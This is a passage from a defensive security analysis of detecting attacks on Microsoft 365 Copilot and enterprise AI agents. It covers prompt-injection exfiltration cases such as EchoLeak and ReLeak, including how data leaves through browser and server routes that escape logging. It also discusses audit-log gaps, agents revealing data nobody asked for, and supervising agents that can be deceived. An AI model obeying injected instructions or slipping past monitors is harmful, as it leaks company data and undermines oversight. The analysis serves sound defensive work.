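| Data at risk | Copilot's working context | Emails, calendar and indexed files the user could open | Data the user could open |
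| Fixed | May 2025 | By 15 June 2026 | 17 September, 11 and 15 November 2026 |
| Route out | User's app, then a Microsoft service | User's browser, then Bing's servers | Browser, then Bing's servers; or Microsoft's servers alone |

### Who could have noticed the leaks

The route the stolen data takes determines which records a company could have had. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Bing version of ReLeak, the user's device made the first connection. A sensor on the company's network could record it, but it would look like any other encrypted connection to Microsoft. A company that decrypts its web traffic could in principle find the stolen data in the requested address. Varonis also recommends looking for links to Copilot's search page that contain suspicious instructions. This works only if browser or web logs keep full addresses, not just site names.

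The other two ReLeak routes left no trace on the company's network, because Microsoft's servers sent the data. The document route could continue after the chat had ended, according to Punto Informatico, though it also left a file in OneDrive or SharePoint that a careful user might question. The code route worked even though Microsoft's documentation says that Copilot's code execution environment blocks outgoing traffic. A company that relied on the documentation would have had no reason to check that environment.

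Other suppliers' assistants can have the same problem. The security company Radware found a flaw called ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent could read a user's email and send data straight from OpenAI's servers. Radware says in an announcement carried by CIO Influence that the attack "leaves no network level evidence".

Microsoft's injection classifiers failed to stop the emails used in EchoLeak and ReLeak, so the injection flag in Copilot's audit record would presumably have been false. The list of opened items might not have helped much with EchoLeak either, because the attack could take data that Copilot had already fetched for the user's own question. The record might have looked like a normal request with one extra email from outside, and a purchasing clerk's requests routinely involve outside emails. The stored response would have been better evidence because it contained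 a web address with company data in it, but the audit record omits responses.

The search in a SearchLeak attack should stand out if it concerned security codes or salary files that the user had never asked about. But the instructions arrived through the search page's own query field, so the log may well show them as the user's own. An investigator who didn't check the browser history could wrongly conclude that the user was stealing data.

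Companies now have a precaution they lacked in 2025. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) reports that administrators can now stop Copilot from drawing on external or untrusted emails. The setting is a preview and off by default. It should block attacks that begin with an email from outside, but not those that begin with a link, as SearchLeak did, or with an email from a colleague's hijacked account. It would also make Copilot less useful to the clerk, because Copilot could no longer use her suppliers' emails to answer them.

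### A policy that stopped working

Copilot has also failed without any attacker. In early 2026, it summarised emails that companies had labelled "Confidential", even though their data loss prevention policies barred it from processing items with that label. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324.

The fault affected messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected, but notes that threads in Sent Items presumably include other people's messages. Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*).

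That is reassuring about colleagues reading each other's mail, but less so about account takeover, because an intruder using the clerk's account has her permissions. The policy would normally stop him from having Copilot summarise her confidential messages, but it didn't during the fault. He could still have opened them one by one, but a summary makes his work much easier, as Barracuda's test illustrates.

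Customer reports, rather than an automatic alert, seem to have revealed the fault. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) dates the first of these reports to 21 January. Some news stories treat that as the day the fault began, but it may have started earlier, since customers could already observe it by then. Microsoft acknowledged the problem in a notice to administrators in February and was rolling out a fix by the 10th.

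One expert who wrote about the fault had an affected Microsoft 365 environment himself, but learned of the problem only from a reader's comment. The fix had arrived by the time he tested it. He sent a message about an invented "Project Bunny" with the Confidential label, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content because of the label.

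Any company can repeat that test every week, and it would have detected this fault if it had included Sent Items and Drafts. The test suits this problem better than anomaly detection does, because the users were asking ordinary questions.

An analyst could also have looked for past cases by searching the audit log for successful reads of emails labelled confidential. This search could have missed cases if the fault also affected the log. For example, if Copilot had wrongly treated an email as unlabelled, the label might be missing from the log.

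According to Knutsson in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many organisations were affected. It classified the notice as an advisory, which usually means the problem is limited. But customers can't judge how much the fault exposed without a count or list of the emails involved.

### Agents that go further than the request

An agent that does something nobody asked for is harder to document, because the evidence has to include both what the user wanted and what the agent did. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* describes a related problem. Bargury told Fortune that his company had seen "many cases" in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had access to it. His remark is a reason to investigate, but it does not measure the risk, because the article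 gives no figures and names none of the companies, and his firm sells AI security.

The discussion started with a fictional example, a TikTok sketch in which an employee asks for help with her performance goals and learns from Copilot's answer that she may lose her job in February. Copilot had found a confidential restructuring plan that she had permission to open, probably because somebody had shared it too widely.

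Nobody asked for the restructuring plan, and the access control worked as designed. If a company's log recorded such a case, it would show the employee's request and list the plan among the items opened. The plan might stand out against her usual requests, especially if it had a label, but an alert would come after she had read the answer. Bargury recommends assuming that agents will find sensitive data and concentrating on detecting this quickly. In this example, correcting the sharing settings beforehand would have helped more than quick detection.

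None of these examples involves an agent taking an unwanted action, such as accepting a supplier's price increase. An undesirable answer is a less serious failure because a person can still decide not to act on it. The examples also don't show how often agents exceed their instructions.

### What "no known exploitation" is worth

A demonstration shows that an attack worked at least once under the conditions the researchers chose, but not how many attempts failed beforehand. Most attempts in the LLMail-Inject competition failed, so a report on only the successful ones would have made the defences look ineffective. ReLeak also used AI agents to generate and test its prompts. A small-time fraudster may not have such agents now, but probably will soon.

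Public statements about harm to customers vary in strength. Ravia writes that Aim was "not aware" of any affected customers, and also that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. Reddy and Gujral report a weaker statement from Microsoft, that there was no evidence of exploitation. Microsoft made a similar statement about SearchLeak, according to The Next Web. For ReLeak, Infosecurity Magazine cites only Cato, which said it was not aware of affected customers.

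How much such a statement should reassure a company depends on how likely a search was to find an attack. Suppose the probability that somebody exploited a flaw was *p* before anyone searched, and that a search would detect such an attack with probability *q*. If the search finds nothing, the probability that an attack nevertheless took place is

*p* × (1 − *q*) / (*p* × (1 − *q*) + 1 − *p*).

With an invented starting probability of 10%, the results are:

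| Chance that the search would find an attack | Probability of an attack after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

*q* is probably near the top of the table for the researchers who found the flaws. They can study Copilot from outside and hear from their own customers, but they can't search the logs of every company that uses it. Cato's statement is honest, but it is almost no evidence of whether criminals used ReLeak.

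Microsoft is in a much better position because every one of these attacks passed through its services. Once it knew the route, it could search its records for matching requests. If it kept complete logs for the whole period and searched them all, *q* could be 90% or more. But in its reported statements, Microsoft doesn't say which logs it searched, how far back they went, or how long each flaw had existed before researchers found it. Microsoft also has an interest in the answer, since it sells Copilot. Its statements may still be true, but customers have to take them on trust.

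A customer who wants to check whether it was attacked has less evidence than Microsoft and starts later. Under the default retention of 180 days, a company that read about EchoLeak on 11 June 2025 could search its audit records back to mid-December 2024. Some Copilot records from that time lacked file details, so finding nothing would have been weak evidence that no attack had occurred.

Stored text can be deleted before a company knows to check it. A company that deletes Copilot conversations after 30 days and first heard of the ReLeak flaws on 3 December 2026 would already have lost the responses from before the September fix. At that time, two of the three flaws also had no details in the public register of vulnerabilities, which many security teams use to decide what to look for.

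Victims are less likely to notice stolen data than stolen money. An unpaid supplier eventually complains, but a company whose contract prices have leaked may lose a few negotiations without knowing why. The absence of known victims is therefore weaker evidence against data theft than against payment fraud.

Companies can improve *q* for the next flaw by retaining the text for longer. ReLeak became public 105 to 127 days after the researchers reported it, and EchoLeak about five months after. A company that kept Copilot's responses for six months could have searched all of both periods, but it would also have had more sensitive text to protect.

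## Detection products in use and how they combine signals

Security products for office assistants mostly combine weak signals. A blocked prompt, a sign-in from a new place or a new mailbox rule may mean little alone, but together in one account they can justify an alert. Requiring several signals reduces false alarms, though by less than a simple calculation suggests, and it misses more attacks. Microsoft has explained which signals its products combine, but it didn't say in its announcement of the Copilot alerts how often they are right.

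### Alerts about Copilot

Copilot blocks prompts it detects as attacks and ignores instructions it detects as injected. According to Microsoft, security teams could not see these attempts until it connected Copilot to Defender, its threat-detection suite. Defender now raises an alert when an attempt comes from a user, internet address or session it has already classified as risky. An analyst can then examine the account's other activity and disable the account if necessary.

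An alert about an attack that Copilot has already stopped is still useful, because the attacker will probably reword the prompt and try again. If an intruder in the clerk's account spends ten minutes trying to make Copilot break its rules, the failures may be the only warning before an attempt succeeds.

Combining risky sign-ins with prompt injection flags is less useful when the injection is indirect, because the victim's sign-in usually looks normal. If a clerk asks the assistant about a poisoned file from her usual laptop, the combined alert may not appear. An analyst can still find the injection by searching Defender's `CloudAppEvents` table, which holds the injection flag and a reference to the file. Microsoft's description of the alerts and the table mentions injections in SharePoint files but not in email. A company concerned about messages from its suppliers would need to test whether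 flagged emails also appear in the table.

An employee who asks Copilot to list what the company pays each supplier isn't injecting anything, so neither flag applies. Purview's insider-risk tool suits this case better because analysts can read the prompts behind a warning. Purview's data loss prevention rules also log interactions with sensitive data, according to Microsoft, and a sudden increase in those interactions could be a reason to investigate.

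### Investigating an alert

In June 2026, Microsoft published an investigation playbook for Copilot and its Azure AI services. Investigators first establish the scope, meaning who used the assistant, when, and through which service. They then establish the context, which covers what the assistant opened, what data it may have exposed, and whether this fits the expected behaviour. They weigh signals such as a suspected injection, unusual use or a leaked password only after these two steps.

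Analysts need some discipline to leave the alert until last, because it usually starts the investigation. Suppose the clerk pastes a strange email into Copilot and asks whether it is genuine. If the email contains an injected instruction, Copilot may flag her prompt as an attack. An analyst who starts from the flag will suspect her, whereas first establishing that she was on her usual laptop and had received the email two minutes earlier would lead the analyst to see her question as a sensible precaution.

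The playbook relies mainly on metadata about identity, time and the items involved, so an investigator who needs the wording must retrieve it separately. For agents, the playbook adds questions about which ones the company has deployed, how it configured them, what data they may use, and whether they used that permission as expected.

Microsoft's other playbook, for prompt abuse, starts earlier, with finding out which AI tools employees use. The remaining steps are to monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate, and keep the list of approved tools up to date. Microsoft overstates the protection this gives when it writes that, with the recommended monitoring and filters in place, "hidden instructions cannot mislead summaries". The emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak got past Microsoft's own classifiers, so companies can't rely on that claim.

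### Three signals in one account

Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts and watches for an unusual sign-in, a new mailbox rule, and an assistant search for pending payments. (Barracuda's red team left all three kinds of trace in its test.) On any day, 1% of harmless accounts have an unusual sign-in, 1% have a new rule and 0.5% have a payment search. All the rates in this example are invented. If the events are independent, the number of harmless accounts with all three is

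10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.005 a day,

or one false alarm every 200 days.

In ordinary office work these signals are not independent, because one harmless event can trigger several of them. A clerk who comes back from holiday to a new laptop signs in from an unfamiliar device, creates an inbox rule to sort the backlog, and asks Copilot which payments are waiting. Suppose that 20% of harmless unusual sign-ins come with a new rule, and that 10% of those accounts also have a payment search. Then 100 harmless unusual sign-ins a day would leave 20 accounts with the first two signals, 2 of which would have all three. That is 400 times as many false alarms as there would be if the signals were independent, even though each signal alone is just as reliable.

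If the signals independently detect 80%, 70% and 60% of account takeovers, all three will detect the same takeover about 34% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). Misses can also be related, so the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on how they overlap. At 34%, a company with one takeover a month would get about one true alert every three months, among roughly 180 false ones.

A company can instead raise an alert when any two signals appear. The table assumes that 10% of harmless unusual sign-ins come with a payment search, whether or not there is also a new rule:

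| Signals needed for an alert | False alarms a day, independent events | False alarms a day, related events | Recall, independent signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 248 | 220 | 98% |
| At least two | 2 | 28 | 79% |
| All three | 0.005 | 2 | 34% |

If the events were independent, two signals would clearly be the best choice. When the events are related, the choice is between 28 false alarms a day and missing two-thirds of the takeovers. A risk score allows a compromise because it can give strong signals more weight than weak ones. Defender's identity risk score, which Microsoft introduced as a preview, merges the signals for an account.

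A rule that requires all three signals on the same day will miss some intruders, because about half of those in the 2020 study of hijacked accounts were active for at least a day. Widening the window to a week raises false alarms from 0.035 a week to about 1.6, even if the events are independent.

To join the signals at all, the company needs the logs in one system, and the logs arrive in different tables:

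| Activity | Table |
|---|---|
| Sign-ins by people | `SigninLogs` |
| Sign-ins by agents with their own identity | `AADServicePrincipalSignInLogs` |
| Copilot activity | `CopilotActivity` in Sentinel |
| Activity in cloud apps, including injection flags | `CloudAppEvents` |
| Alerts | `AlertInfo` |

*Control 3.9*, an independent guide to setting up Sentinel, warns against assuming that the first table covers agents. A rule that checks only that table would miss an agent's sign-in from a new address.

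The payment search is the hardest signal to get. According to the same guide, the Copilot connector supplies metadata about prompts and responses. Without the wording, the rule has to detect the search from the items Copilot opened, such as several invoices in a row. It would probably miss an intruder who finds the payment in a single email thread.

Data retention limits how far back a search for past cases can go. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a preview in which Defender keeps its data for 90 days. Copilot's audit records are kept for 180 days by default, but a search that joins the two can go back only 90 days unless the customer has stored Defender's data elsewhere.

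### Which agents Defender can see

Agents in Microsoft 365 "aren't monitored by default", according to LevelBlue's *Monitoring Agents and SaaS AI Platforms with Microsoft Agent 365 [Part 1]*. LevelBlue sells security monitoring, so it has a reason to say so, but setup instructions from Compass Security, another security company, support the claim.

Agent 365 is Microsoft's central tool for managing agents. According to Microsoft, it keeps a register of a company's agents and lets administrators quarantine the ones they haven't approved. Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reports that Agent 365 held more than 50 million agents by November 2026. Scalzi's *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (2026), written for Compass Security, explains that Defender gets its information about agents through Agent 365. It covers agents that employees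 build in Copilot Studio or in Copilot's own Agent Builder, agents that programmers build in Microsoft's Foundry, outside agents built with Microsoft's development kit, and some agents that run on employees' computers.

Copilot isn't on the list, because Microsoft runs it and the customer didn't build it. A company that buys Agent 365 to monitor the clerk's assistant will find the agents her colleagues built, but her own Copilot activity will stay in Purview until someone connects it to Sentinel.

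Some features need the Agent 365 add-on or Microsoft's E7 subscription. From July 2026, both include access policies and risk detection for agents, according to Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026). AdminDroid, which sells administration software for Microsoft 365, reports that companies without an E5 or E7 subscription also need separate licences for Entra, Microsoft's identity service.

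After buying the licence, an administrator has to turn on the protection and connect the data sources. If the company uses Copilot Studio, a further setting lets Defender inspect each tool call before the agent makes it, block suspicious calls and raise an alert. This is an advantage over detectors that need a finished trace. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* reports that Defender also inspects the prompts and responses of Copilot Studio and Foundry agents for attacks, leaked credentials and unauthorised access to sensitive information.

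Scalzi found that Defender's default rules only record suspicious actions, and he recommends adding a rule that blocks them for all agents. A company that doesn't yet know its false-positive rate might do better to keep the default for a few weeks and count how many harmless actions Defender would have blocked. Scalzi also recommends letting Defender collect excerpts of prompts as evidence. Microsoft says it removes sensitive information from the excerpts, but Scalzi visibly doubts this.

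Defender can discover far more types of agents on employees' computers than it can monitor while they run. By October 2026, Microsoft had announced that Defender could discover 60 types. Scalzi's November list of those it can monitor has four entries, all coding tools: Claude Code, Codex CLI, and two versions of GitHub Copilot. This protection was still in a test version, and he advises trying it on a few machines first.

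### Telling the agent from the user

If an agent works through a clerk's account, its actions appear under her name. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID addresses this by giving the agent its own entry in the company's directory, with an owner, sign-in logs and a risk score. An analyst can then distinguish the agent's actions from the clerk's, and the company can block one without blocking the other.

This works only if the agent uses its own identity. PowerDMARC, an email security company, points out that when a user signs in to an agent, the agent can work with the user's delegated permissions. The access policy then applies to the user, and the agent's risk score has no effect. This is a serious gap for office work, where Microsoft writes that agents act "often with users' own permissions". To restrict such an agent when it goes wrong, the company may have to restrict the user too.

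Abdo (2026), who runs Microsoft's identity and network access division, announced a more ambitious version on 19 October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes it in detail. Under Dynamic Permissions, an agent receives only the access it needs for an approved task and loses that access when the task ends. It can never have more authority than its user. An agent that reconciles the clerk's invoices would have access to the invoices, but not to her calendar or the rest of her mailbox.

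An agent with the right access can still encounter a malicious instruction, so Microsoft also announced a continuously updated score called Dynamic Agent Risk. It combines signals from the agent's identity, device, network and data, and accounts for how much damage the agent could do. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* reports that the inputs include tool calls and the origin and sensitivity of the data passing through them. The score rises when the agent's actions seem to drift from what its user or the company intended.

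A higher risk score leads to tighter limits. In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses reads a suspicious instruction and attempts something unrelated. The system removes its permission to approve expenses but lets it keep reviewing them. If the risk keeps rising, the system can isolate or stop the agent.

These graduated limits are probably the most useful part of the announcement, because they make false alarms less disruptive. If a company runs 100,000 agents and the score wrongly rises for 0.1% of them each day, stopping every flagged agent would interrupt 100 tasks a day, while requiring approval before the next payment would only make 100 people click a button. A company could therefore accept a more sensitive detector for requiring approval than for stopping agents.

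The score is still only as accurate as the system's estimate of what the user intended, and a vague instruction such as "sort this out with the supplier" gives the system little to compare the assistant's actions with.

### Agents that supervise agents

Microsoft created its Guardian Agents because security staff can't check every alert once a company has thousands of agents, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026). Guardian Agents are part of Project Perception, a system of security agents that Microsoft introduced in July. When a risk score changes, a Guardian Agent investigates why and either recommends limits or applies them itself. People set the policies and decide which actions need approval.

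Using agents for this creates some tension. Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. Abdo wrote that "we should not ask a model to be its own security authority", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*. Microsoft responds by keeping the controls outside the model and enforcing them with ordinary software. Riley (2026) notes in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* that an agent confined to Microsoft's sandbox can't switch off the monitoring, because the monitoring runs outside the sandbox.

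A Guardian Agent that is protected against sabotage can still be deceived. To work out why an agent's risk changed, it may have to read the same poisoned email that misled the agent. If the email misleads the Guardian Agent too, it may classify the activity as harmless or stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Fixed restrictions on what a Guardian Agent may do would limit the damage. A company should also test its supervising agents with injected instructions, as it would an assistant.

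Help Net Security gives no release date for the October features. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that four of Perception's defensive agents became generally available at Microsoft's Ignite conference on 17 November. They sort alerts, investigate attacks, write detection rules and supply information about threats. These tasks could save an analyst time, but they don't include the continuous supervision of other agents that Microsoft described in October.

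### Google and outside suppliers

Google's logs could support a rule that combines signals, much like the one for Microsoft. A company could look for an unusual sign-in, a new forwarding filter and Gemini reading a series of invoices, all in the same account.

In November 2026, Microsoft released a Defender preview that assesses the security of agents on Google Gemini and Vertex AI, as well as Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic's Claude. Customers first have to connect those platforms to Agent 365. The preview assesses an agent's setup, so it could warn that the agent has access to the payroll, but detecting that the agent has just copied the payroll requires a record of its activity.

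An outside supplier can add skilled analysts and better rules, but not always better evidence. LevelBlue's advice on monitoring Microsoft 365 agents relies on Agent 365 and Defender, so LevelBlue would also miss any event missing from Microsoft's log. A supplier that collects its own data, for example through an email filter or a gateway for tool calls, gives the company a second record to check against Microsoft's.

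### How well the products work

Microsoft's announcement of the Defender alerts for Copilot gives no recall, false-positive rate or time to detection, and neither does Help Net Security's account of the October features. Microsoft's expense agent example illustrates detection but doesn't test it. Business Standard reports Microsoft's figure of more than 165 trillion signals a day, which measures how much data Microsoft collects, not detection accuracy.

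In the LLMail-Inject study, text classifiers such as Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught at most 68% of the attack emails. If Copilot uses a similar classifier, a Copilot alert that requires both a classifier detection and a risky user, address or session can't catch more attacks than the classifier alone, and it will probably catch far fewer.

A buyer can fill part of the gap by rehearsing an attack. The security team signs in to a test account from a new device, creates a suspicious mailbox rule and asks the assistant for pending payments, then notes which alerts appear and how long they take. Ten rehearsals are enough to expose a rule that doesn't work, but even if the product catches all ten, its true recall could be as low as 74% (at the 95% confidence level).

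Time to detection deserves as much attention as recall, because Copilot can find a pending transfer in seconds, while the audit entry may arrive much later.

### Controls that need no alert

The strongest protection against a fraudulent change of bank details is still for the payments desk to call the supplier on a number already on file.

Suppose the desk makes this call for 90% of changes, and each call exposes any fraud. Then, without any detection software, 10% of frauds would succeed. The alert that requires all three signals has a recall of 34%, so relying on it alone would let 66% through. Using both would reduce the share to 6.6%, provided the alert always arrives in time and catches frauds independently of the calls. The alert is worth having, but getting the desk to make the remaining 10% of calls would stop more fraud.

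Narrower access limits what an intruder or an injected instruction can reach, even if nobody notices the attack. But a clerk who can open only her own suppliers' invoices can't cover for a sick colleague until somebody widens her access. Temporary permissions reduce this problem for agents. Microsoft's plan leaves employees' own access unchanged, though, so their employer still has to restrict access to files that people have shared too widely.

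Approval before sending helps with injected instructions and misunderstandings if the clerk reads the message. It doesn't stop an intruder in her account, who can approve his own email. For messages that change payment details, the company could require a second person to approve from a different account. People are also less likely to approve by habit if this is required only for a few important messages.

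Controls can fail without anyone noticing, as the fault with confidential emails showed in early 2026. The company can test them as it tests its detectors, for example by sending the payments desk a harmless request to change a supplier's account number and checking whether anyone phones to verify it.
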